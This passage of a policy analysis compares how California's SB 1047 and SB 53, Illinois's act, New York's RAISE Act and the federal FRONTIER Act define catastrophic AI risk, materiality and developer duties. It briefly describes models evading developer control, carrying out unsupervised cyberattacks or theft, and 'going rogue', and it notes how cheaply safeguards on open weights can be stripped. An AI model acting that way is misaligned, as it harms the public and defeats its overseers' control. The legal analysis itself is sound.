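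The bill could have been hardest on developers of open-weight models. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model, but it loses these controls once it publishes the weights. The bill would have made it responsible for most modified copies too. Brookings, which defended the bill against many of its critics, noted that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If safeguards are so easy to remove, reasonable care may require withholding the weights of a dangerous model. The California Chamber of Commerce wanted liability to rest with the user who intended the harm. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) predicted that the bill would hinder investment and weaken American leadership in AI.

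Supporters replied that developers already owed reasonable care under ordinary negligence law. According to the section-by-section summary, the bill only made this duty clearer. The bill did not require developers of open models to be able to shut down copies outside their control. Brookings added that the bill would burden open releases only to the extent that negligence law did not already do so.

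This is a good reply to the complaint about "reasonable care", a standard juries apply every day. It is a weaker defence of the bill as a whole, because negligence law does not generally require a company to publish a safety plan, hire an auditor or hold back a product before anyone is hurt. The August guide by thezvi was more candid, presenting transparency as the bill's main addition to existing law.

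Supporters also cited the size of the potential harms and the small number of companies affected. The Assembly committee's staff called basic risk assessments "the bare minimum" for models that might cause mass casualties. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, endorsed the bill. The threat of a catastrophe justifies precautions that would be excessive for ordinary products, but the bill's duties would still have been unclear because developers have little evidence about the probability of events that have never happened.

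Anthropic offered the best answer to the argument that only the criminal should be liable. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, nobody blames the manufacturer, who could not have prevented it, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse. This is convincing for a model that the developer runs itself, but less so for an open-weight model, since anyone can cheaply undo the training. The developer then has to decide whether to publish the weights, and opponents feared that the bill would take that choice away.

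### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's definition of a covered model. He thought that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He did not mention critical harm or the phrase "materially enable".

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He was right about the paperwork, because a company would have needed a protocol and an audit even if its customers only used the model to summarize emails. But the company would have had to control only the risk of critical harm. Context of use is also a poor guide to weapons risk, because the user in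 the test case could get all the help they needed from an ordinary chatbot at home, without any sensitive data.

Newsom objected that small models may be dangerous too, which would call for covering more models, and that the bill burdened harmless uses, which would call for covering fewer. A legislator could meet both objections by replacing the compute threshold with a direct test of what each model can do. The definition of a dangerous contribution would then matter much more, because it would determine which developers had any duties.

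Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before regulating AI, and he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not act, but he wanted any law to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

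## California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend how California should regulate frontier models. The group reported in June 2025, and Senator Wiener drew on its recommendations for SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires developers to disclose how they handle the risk of mass-casualty harm and requires the largest of them to comply with what they publish.

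### The definition of catastrophic risk

The law's central term is "catastrophic risk". In the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a risk has to meet five conditions:

- It is "a foreseeable and material risk".
- The risk is that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm.
- The harm is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or property losses of over $1 billion.
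- The harm arises from "a single incident".
- In that incident, the model does one of three things. It provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, it commits a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or it evades the control of its developer or user.

The serious crimes are acts by the model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed them. The law also excludes risks from publicly accessible information, lawful federal government activity, and the model's combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

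The second condition concerns the developer's conduct, and covers more than releasing a model. "Storage" would cover a company that protected its model's weights so badly that a terrorist group copied them. "Use" covers a model that the company runs only internally.

The law counts deaths and serious injuries together, so the test case, with 30 people dead and 40 seriously injured, meets the third condition. The law does not define "serious injury". If 25 of the injured had needed only minor treatment, the total would be 45 and the attack would not meet the condition. As with SB 1047's missing number, the lack of a definition matters mainly after an attack, when the developer has to decide whether it must report the attack.

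SB 53's dollar threshold also applies to weapons, unlike SB 1047's, so a radiological attack that hurt nobody could count if the damage was large enough. A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage, however large. SB 53 also drops SB 1047's catch-all for other harms of comparable severity, so developers can see every kind of harm that counts.

### Materiality, twice

The word "material" appears once for the risk and once for the contribution, and a model can pass one test and fail the other.

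Suppose a developer is almost certain that an attacker among its hundreds of millions of users will someday ask its model to correct the grammar in a message to an accomplice. The risk is high, but the model's contribution is trivial. Now suppose another model could supply nearly all the knowledge an attacker needs, but only to someone who defeats several independent safeguards, and its developer puts the chance of that at one in ten million. The contribution would clearly be material, but the risk might not be.

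Safeguards therefore matter under SB 53 because they make the harm less likely, whereas they did not affect whether a model met the definition in the 2023 executive order. But SB 53 does not specify how likely a harm must be for the risk to be "material", so it is unclear whether the term covers harms that are unlikely but enormous. The word "serious" in the order left the same doubt.

SB 53's verb, "contribute," is easier to satisfy than SB 1047's "enable." Help that only saves an attacker time can contribute to an attack, though it may not enable one.

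### A series of small attacks

Suppose one person uses a model to help carry out six chemical attacks in six weeks, each seriously injuring 12 people. The attacks seriously injure 72 people in total, but if each is a separate incident, none exceeds the threshold of 50 and the series does not meet the definition.

An earlier version of the bill would have counted the combined harm from six attacks on the same morning. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (July 2025), the harm could then arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators later removed "scheme" and "course of conduct". A lawyer could still argue that the six attacks were one incident, because the law doesn't define the word and requires courts to interpret the act liberally. But a court might also infer from the deletion that legislators wanted each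 attack counted separately.

The release of a contagious agent is easier to classify because all the harm would arise from one release, even though people might fall ill for months afterwards. Theft is harder to classify. If a model working without supervision stole $2,000 from each of 600,000 people, the losses would total $1.2 billion, and a court would have to decide whether the thefts were one incident or 600,000.

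This condition also affects what developers look for. If a company found that its model made small attacks much easier but large ones only slightly easier, it could leave that finding out of its assessment of catastrophic risk, even if the small attacks would kill more people in total.

### How the definition changed during 2025

The table compares the July version with the enacted law.

| Part of the definition | July 2025 | Enacted law |
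|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | more than 100 | more than 50 |
| Event | a single incident, scheme or course of conduct | a single incident |
| Cyberattacks | the model conducts or assists in one | the model conducts one with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes by the model | extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
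| Models | any foundation model of a covered developer | only models above 10^26 operations |
| Exclusions | none | public information, lawful federal activity, other software |

Halving the number of casualties required broadened the definition, but nearly every other change narrowed it. The same committee's second analysis, *SB 53* (September 2025), explains that legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill.

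The July version of the bill separately defined "dangerous capability" as a model's capacity to do any of four listed things. Legislators then moved that list into the definition of "catastrophic risk", which now refers to an incident in which a model actually does one of them. The change makes little difference to a developer assessing future risks, who must still consider what the model might do.

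The change to cyberattacks matters more. Suppose human hackers used a model to find a flaw in a power grid's software and caused a blackout that killed 200 people. The July version would have covered this because the model assisted in a cyberattack. The enacted law probably doesn't, because humans directed the attack. If the same people had used the model to build a chemical weapon, its help could have counted. Neither analysis explains why help from a model should matter for one kind of attack but not the other.

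The expert group had recommended that lawmakers focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what older technology such as search engines already poses. The committee's staff thought the definition had this focus, because each kind of conduct it lists had once required expert knowledge. But the definition does not require developers to compare an attacker who has the model with one who doesn't. The parts closest to such a comparison are the exclusion for public information and the phrase "expert-level assistance".

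### What developers have to do

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines what developers have to assess, publish and report. The law does not ban the release of a model, however large the risk.

The heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun training a frontier model and whose annual revenue, including its affiliates', exceeds $500 million. It must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing its approach to ten topics. One is the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", which the company chooses itself. One company could set its threshold at helping a complete beginner build a weapon, another at saving a trained scientist six months, and both would comply.

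By the time the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send summaries of its risk assessments for models it uses internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

A large developer must follow its own framework. If it promises in the framework not to release a model above some threshold without certain safeguards, the Attorney General can sue it for breaking that promise. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

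All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". If the model's help in the test case meets the definition, its developer would have to report the attack.

A developer might also find the conversations while the user is still building the weapon. The law requires disclosure to a suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". Read literally, this requirement does not apply here, because nobody has been harmed yet and so there is no critical safety incident. The committee's staff seem to have expected it to apply, since their example of an incident that calls for immediate notice to law enforcement is a developer's discovery that its model helped develop a bioweapon. Most companies would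 presumably call the police anyway, but a law about catastrophic risk should not leave this in doubt.

### Disclosure without mitigation

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a model for federal law. Its main complaint is that a company that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty to reduce it. The group adds that nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments. A company could publish a framework that amounts to doing almost nothing, or drop a commitment it regretted by publishing a new policy.

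SB 53 defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. A document without any mitigation arguably isn't a framework, so the Attorney General might be able to challenge it. But a framework with weak mitigation would pass, since the law sets no minimum standard. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which may embarrass the company but doesn't prevent it from making the change.

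Companies still have some reason to act on the risks they find, because SB 53 leaves duties under other laws, including ordinary negligence law, in place. If a company published an assessment that found a material risk and then did nothing, an injured person could use the assessment to show that the company had foreseen the harm. This also gives companies a reason not to find material risks. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Because SB 53 doesn't define "material", a company could often defend an optimistic assessment as reasonable.

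The case for starting with transparency is that lawmakers do not yet know which precautions work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes an evidence dilemma in which premature rules may entrench ineffective policies, but delay may leave the public exposed to serious harm. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies have much of the expertise, so they design the precautions and disclose their reasons, and the government checks their claims.

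The committee quotes a letter in which Anthropic supported the bill for a different reason. Anthropic argued that several leading developers already published safety policies, but that competition could tempt them to cut back. A legal duty to publish, it said, would keep any company from gaining an advantage by cutting back.

These are good reasons to require disclosure, but they do not explain why California stopped there. The expert group itself had written that transparency alone was insufficient and that companies' claims needed independent verification. The committee's July amendments would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators later removed that requirement. The remaining checks on companies are mostly incident reports, legal protection for employees who report dangers, and whatever the Attorney General can find out. Singer and colleagues also want California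 to strengthen its evaluation of AI. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, even Newsom said that the law "does a little, not enough".

### The compute threshold

SB 53 applies to a model only if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations. In December 2026, Anthropic reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations to train.

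These models may still be covered by SB 53, because the law also counts computation used after the original training run. The total includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Reinforcement learning is training by reward, and developers use it heavily to teach models to reason. If a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, neither stage reaches the threshold of 10^26, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model.

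Anthropic's statement therefore establishes the legal status of its models only if the company counted the same operations that the statute counts. If it did, most of its 2026 models are not frontier models under California law, however capable they are. The statute also does not mention the computing used when one model generates training data for another. A developer could train a very large model, use its outputs to train a smaller one, and argue that only the smaller model's own training counts.

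SB 53 does not require a developer to apply its framework, publish a risk assessment or report incidents for a model below the threshold, though the developer may do so voluntarily. The law's employee protections cover more models because they use a second definition of catastrophic risk that refers to any foundation model. An employee responsible for safety at a frontier developer could therefore report a serious danger from a smaller model and still be protected.

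The July version of the bill would have handled small but very capable models better. Once a company had trained one model with more than 10^26 operations, the bill covered its other foundation models too. The company could exclude models that posed no material catastrophic risk, but its protocol had to explain how it decided this.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to a different limit, the revenue threshold, saying it let small companies with dangerous models escape the main duties. They gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of what a small company can build. The legislature accepted part of this point, acknowledging in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

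SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department could propose a test based on capabilities, but the law also directs it to prefer definitions that companies can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets those criteria much better than any measure of uplift.

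The required review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", so no agency has a duty to tell the legislature if the phrase "single incident" turns out to exclude the attacks that models most often assist. For the three terms under review, the department can only recommend changes. Earlier drafts let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but under the enacted law only the legislature can change the definitions.

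### Illinois and enforcement so far

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, has a definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to California's, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on July 6, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers do not need a framework until 2028. They must report incidents within 72 hours, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

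The main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028. This addresses the complaint that nobody checks whether companies keep their commitments, but it does less about weak commitments. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the company substantially complied with the law's requirements, and a company with undemanding thresholds could comply easily. The same text requires a yearly state report that may recommend changes to any part of the act, so Illinois officials could use it to propose a better definition of catastrophic risk.

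A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, attaches SB 53's definition to a much stronger rule. It would forbid a large frontier developer from using or deploying a frontier model if doing so "would pose unreasonable catastrophic risk". The definition could therefore support a ban, but whether a company could sell its product would then depend on how "material" and "contribute" are interpreted, and companies would have far more reason to dispute those words.

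In September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a formal investigation into what his department calls the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) describes the case as one about models "going rogue". The suit also includes a claim of public nuisance, an old legal doctrine about conduct that harms the community at large (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance'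 in new lawsuit*, 2026).

A public nuisance claim does not depend on SB 53's thresholds. A model that breaks into another company's computers without human direction fits SB 53's description of dangerous conduct, but the intrusion is a realized catastrophic risk only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Other SB 53 rules might apply to a smaller incident, such as a developer's duty to follow its own framework and the ban on misleading statements. A court could decide a case under either of these rules without settling what it means for a model to materially contribute to an attack.

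## New York's RAISE Act, before and after its 2026 rewrite

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California was still amending SB 53. The text resembled SB 1047, with the same phrase "materially enabled" and a ban on some releases. Unlike SB 1047, it also included a test for when harm caused by a human attacker counts as the result of a developer's activities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on condition that legislators rewrite it, and the rewrite removed the test.

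### The text passed in June 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. A large developer must have "caused or materially enabled" the harm by using, storing or releasing a frontier model. The harm must also result either from someone creating or using a CBRN weapon, or from a model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.

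The test case, with 70 people dead or seriously injured, falls 30 short of the 100-person threshold. But the definition does not require all the casualties to come from one incident. Read literally, it would cover nine chemical attacks that each seriously injured 12 people, 108 in total. It also has no exclusion for public information, and it does not require the model's help with a weapon to be expert-level.

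A frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. The term also covered models made from a frontier model by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output) if the distillation cost more than $5 million. This partly closed a gap that SB 53 leaves open. However, the $100 million condition would have excluded more and more models as computing became cheaper.

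Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to publish a safety and security protocol and put appropriate safeguards in place. It could not deploy the model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025), in *The State of State AI Law*, compared the act with the California and Michigan bills of that summer and found such a restriction only in New York's. Even if no one had been hurt, the Attorney General could seek an injunction, or a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

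### The clause on human attackers

Weapons attacks nearly always involve a human attacker, so one sentence at the end of the definition would have mattered in almost every weapons case. It provides that harm by "an intervening human actor" does not count as the result of a developer's activities unless three conditions hold:

- The developer's activities were "a substantial factor in bringing about the harm".
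- The attacker's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.
- A different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

Suppose the attack in the test case had killed 45 people and seriously injured 65, enough to reach the threshold. If a court adopted California's low standard for a substantial factor, the model's help in arranging the facts and correcting a mistake would easily qualify. The developer could argue that all the facts were public, but without an exclusion for public information, that would bear only on how much the help mattered.

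The second condition is harder to meet. Any given user is very unlikely to attack anyone, and a successful attack may be unlikely even among hundreds of millions of users. If "probable" meant more likely than not, the clause would exclude almost every attack, and the weapons part of the definition would cover almost nothing. A court would therefore more likely have taken "probable" to mean the kind of misuse a careful developer expects someone to attempt.

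Whether the third condition holds depends on how the user got the help. If the user openly described a failed attempt at making a weapon and an ordinary filter would have caught it, the developer could reasonably have prevented the harm. If the user split the problem into innocent-looking questions that no reasonable safeguard would have recognized, the attack would not be a critical harm, however much the model helped. The developer could also argue that, after a refusal, the user would have found the same help in a library, but that argument is weaker here because the clause includes harm that safeguards could have "mitigated", and a delay of several years might count as mitigation.

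In *RTFB the RAISE Act*, the commentator Zvi, who supported the bill, read the combined conditions as a robust way to limit the definition to cases where the developer had "screwed up". This is a fair description of the third condition, which resembles a test for negligence. But that condition could have the odd effect of exempting the most dangerous models from the deployment ban. If no reasonable safeguard could stop people from using a model for attacks, those attacks would fail the third condition, so they would not be critical harms and the ban would not apply. A court could avoid this result by treating a decision not to release the model as a security measure, but that option is not in the text.

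An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill had a simpler test. It counted an attacker's harm if the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the attacker to inflict that harm. A developer could have investigated this uplift before release by comparing how people perform with and without the model. The three conditions that replaced this test suit a court examining a single past attack. But nobody could sue for damages under the act, and its main duties applied before release, when a developer had no particular attacker's conduct to examine.

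### The bargain at signing

Both houses passed the bill by large majorities, but Hochul did not accept it as written. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she opened negotiations with a proposal nearly identical to California's SB 53. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, would not accept a bill weakened that much, and the talks stalled for a time. The final agreement used SB 53 as its base and added some stricter terms.

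Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, by the law firm Cooley, explains that she made her signature conditional on chapter amendments, which are changes to a newly signed law that the governor and legislators agree on in advance. Legislators introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The original act was due to take effect on March 19, 90 days after it became law, so it seems to have been in force for eight days before the amendment moved the effective date to January 1, 2027.

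### What the rewrite removed

The amendment to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals and replaces the whole article. Its new definition of "catastrophic risk" is the same as California's, including the exclusions.

| Part of the law | June 2025 | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | more than 50, in a single incident |
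| Causal phrase | caused or materially enabled | materially contribute |
| Harm by a human attacker | three further conditions | no separate test |
| Help with weapons | any kind | expert-level assistance |
| Public information | no exclusion | excluded |
| Large developer | over $100 million spent on compute | over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Distilled models | covered if they cost over $5 million | no separate rule |
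| Unreasonably risky releases | prohibited | no prohibition |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Some of these changes broaden the law. The test case now meets the casualty threshold, and the developer can no longer defend itself by showing that no reasonable safeguard would have worked. But the developer can now argue that the help was not expert-level or that the information was public. The revenue threshold also exempts companies that spend heavily on training but have little revenue. Route Fifty notes that the original test would have covered more foreign developers, such as those in China, which generally have lower revenues.

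The loss of the deployment ban matters most, because it was the only rule that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. A large developer must still explain how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but the law sets no level of risk above which it must not deploy. The remaining ban prohibits a large developer from operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs.

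Cooley also lists yearly audits and whistleblower protections among the provisions the amendment removed. Both were in the earlier print, but legislators had already dropped them before the June vote.

### What New York kept or added

New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. After an attack like the test case, a developer that found the conversations could not wait to report until it was certain that its model had materially contributed. It could still argue that the facts did not support a reasonable belief, since nobody has defined the phrase.

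The rewrite also made the list of incidents that developers have to report much shorter, though the deadline for reporting them is short. The June text covered unauthorized use of a model if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so a developer that caught someone using its model to build a weapon would probably have had to tell the state even if the weapon was unfinished. Under the new text, most kinds of incident count only if someone has already been hurt.

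A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can make rules to implement the law. Cooley notes that California's agency has no similar power. The office could use its rules to explain how developers should judge whether help is expert-level or whether a contribution is material. It could not lower the threshold of 50 people, and a company might challenge a rule that seemed to change the definition rather than implement it. From 2028 the office must also publish a yearly report with any recommended changes to the law. It could recommend changes to the definition of catastrophic risk, which California's required review leaves out.

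The office, known as DIGIT, got its first full-time hire, a deputy director, in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It opened registration for large developers on November 10, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

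Both versions of the act include a clause preserving a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. In the June text, the three conditions determined when blaming the attacker would succeed. The rewrite removes those conditions, so a court would have to turn to ordinary law on intervening crimes. The clause should matter little in a penalty case under the new act, because the Attorney General does not have to prove that anyone was harmed to show that a company failed to publish a document or follow its framework.

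### Was uniform wording worth the loss?

Hochul presented the law as "a unified benchmark" for the leading technology states, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California, saying that it gave companies clearer expectations across state lines. Shared wording also lets courts in one state follow another state's interpretation of "materially contribute", though they do not have to.

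Common wording may also be easier to turn into national law. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress adopt the main elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Some supporters of the common approach would not have wanted the deployment ban. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that required transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

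On the other hand, having two definitions would have added little work for companies. The act applied to only a few large developers, which would have run much the same evaluations for both states because testing cannot predict an attack's exact toll. Uniformity also spread an undefined phrase. With two different texts, legislators elsewhere could have compared how each worked in practice.

Complaints about conflicting state laws continued after the rewrite. Wiley's lawyers still call the act "another unique state standard", mainly because of its reporting deadline. Spangler reports that when Hochul announced the new hire in September, a White House official criticized "a patchwork of conflicting state laws". But Gounardes called the rewritten act the strongest law in the country, and Bores said it had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

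Uniform wording is a good reason to copy California's definition but a weak reason to drop the deployment ban. New York could have adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk and still prohibited releases that create an unreasonable level of it, as one of the Illinois bills would do. Companies would then have assessed the same risk in both states, but New York would have barred the release if the risk was unreasonable.

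## Bills in the US Congress in 2026

In 2026, members of Congress drafted several bills to set national rules for frontier AI, most of which would override parts of the state laws. The most developed is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting). According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed it on July 23 with five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill borrows most of California's definition of catastrophic risk but changes the part about weapons. It would also let the federal government order a company to stop developing or using a model. Congress had enacted none of these bills by early December 2026.

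### How the FRONTIER Act changes California's definition

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, keeps California's "foreseeable and material risk" and "materially contribute" wording, its single-incident requirement, and its thresholds for casualties and damage. The bill's weapons clause requires "assistance that is not publicly available" instead of California's "expert-level assistance", and adds cyber weapons to California's list of CBRN weapons.

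Without the term "expert-level", the developer in the test case could no longer argue that its model's help fell short of an expert's. It would have to argue that the help was public. That would be hard to argue for the correction, because no book or website discusses this user's failed attempt. Trivial help still wouldn't count, because the contribution has to be material.

The FRONTIER Act's addition of cyber weapons partly closes the gap that California's law leaves for cyberattacks that humans direct. If hackers used a model to build a program that shut down a power grid, the model could fall within the definition even if the hackers directed every step. But the program would have to be a "cyber weapon", which the bill does not define. A court might apply the term to any malicious program or only to those that can cause physical damage.

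### Help that another model also gives

The phrase "not publicly available" is hard to reconcile with an exclusion that the bill copies from California. The exclusion covers information that people can find "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer can cite a textbook but not a rival's chatbot. The new phrase, which appears in the weapons clause, does not limit the source in this way.

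Suppose a new closed model can explain why an attempt to make a weapon failed. No published source explains this, but an open-weight model does so for free. Under California's law, expert-level help from the new model would still count. Under the federal text, its developer could argue that the help is publicly available because anyone can download the open-weight model. Two rival companies could also release models with the same dangerous ability and each argue that the other's model makes the help publicly available, so that neither model's help would count.

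The phrase, read literally, would also let a developer point to its own model, since releasing a model publicly makes its help publicly available. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the help as "not otherwise publicly available", which rules out that argument but would still let a developer point to rivals' models.

A judge could reject this reading of the text. If help from other models counted as public, California's limit would have almost no effect in weapons cases, and courts try to avoid interpretations that make part of a law pointless. The sponsors' summary does not resolve the question, because it gives no reason for the new phrase and does not mention rival models. A June draft suggests that the overlap between the phrase and California's exclusion for public information was accidental. That draft contained the phrase but not the exclusion,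 so only the phrase ruled out public information. The sponsors seem to have added the exclusion in July without noticing the overlap.

The question would come up often, because open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months. Supporters of the looser reading could say that restricting one model achieves little when another gives the same help. But under that reading, the definition would stop covering an ability once it became widely available, which is when the most attackers could use it.

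### Weighing benefits against risk

California lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act sets a standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A company meets it if its precautions ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of materially contributing to an attack that kills 20,000 people. The expected toll is 20 deaths a year. If researchers using the model are expected to save 100 lives a year, and nothing else is counted, the benefits outweigh the risk and the precautions are acceptable. Suppose an inexpensive filter would then halve the chance of an attack without affecting the research. A careful company would install it, but the definition does not require it to, because the benefits already outweigh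 the risk. The definition therefore lets a developer leave more risk in place if its model is more useful.

Real comparisons would be much harder because most of a model's benefits are things like time saved at work, and the bill gives no method for comparing them with deaths. Nobody has good evidence about the probability of an attack either, so two honest evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

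The evaluators would be "independent verification organizations", private bodies that the Commerce Department would license. A developer would have to hire one only if it was "very large", meaning it had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. The evaluator would report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about them.

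The bill penalizes a developer that fails to respond, but has no express penalty for one that declines to make the corrections. That developer would still have to publish a summary of the findings, which might embarrass it into acting. The Commerce Department could also apply some pressure by setting minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that large developers must publish and follow.

### Emergency orders

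The government's strongest power depends on another term, "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". If an evaluator finds such a risk in a model whose precautions are not acceptable, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral, and against a frontier developer of any size.

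The Secretary can first issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts a model's development, deployment or internal use, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. This order lasts up to 45 days. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it by making a new finding. Courts cannot intervene until the order is final, except on constitutional claims. A company that disobeys an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million for each day of a violation, and anyone who willfully disobeys could go to prison for up to 10 years.

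The definition of "imminent" may add very little, because a "present" catastrophic risk could be any that exists today, even if nobody is planning an attack. The Secretary could then stop any model that met the basic definition. A company would reply that the words "imminent" and "emergency" require evidence that an attack is close. But if a court agreed, the power would be nearly useless against a model awaiting release, because no attacker could have used it yet. An order issued after an open-weight model's release could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

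Because of these orders, the wording of the definition matters much more than it does in California, where it mainly affects disclosure. Under the FRONTIER Act, a dispute over whether a model's contribution is material could decide whether the company may sell the model. A company facing an order over a weapons risk would have a strong reason to look for a rival model that gave the same help.

Emergency orders would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent an administration from inventing its own procedure, but it would leave the government with no alternative if a court interpreted the definition too narrowly.

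The power to issue emergency orders covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a position the bill would create, could raise this threshold but not lower it. Anthropic's account of how it trained its 2026 models suggests that most of them are below the threshold. If so, the Secretary could not issue an emergency order against those models, however dangerous they were.

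### The June draft

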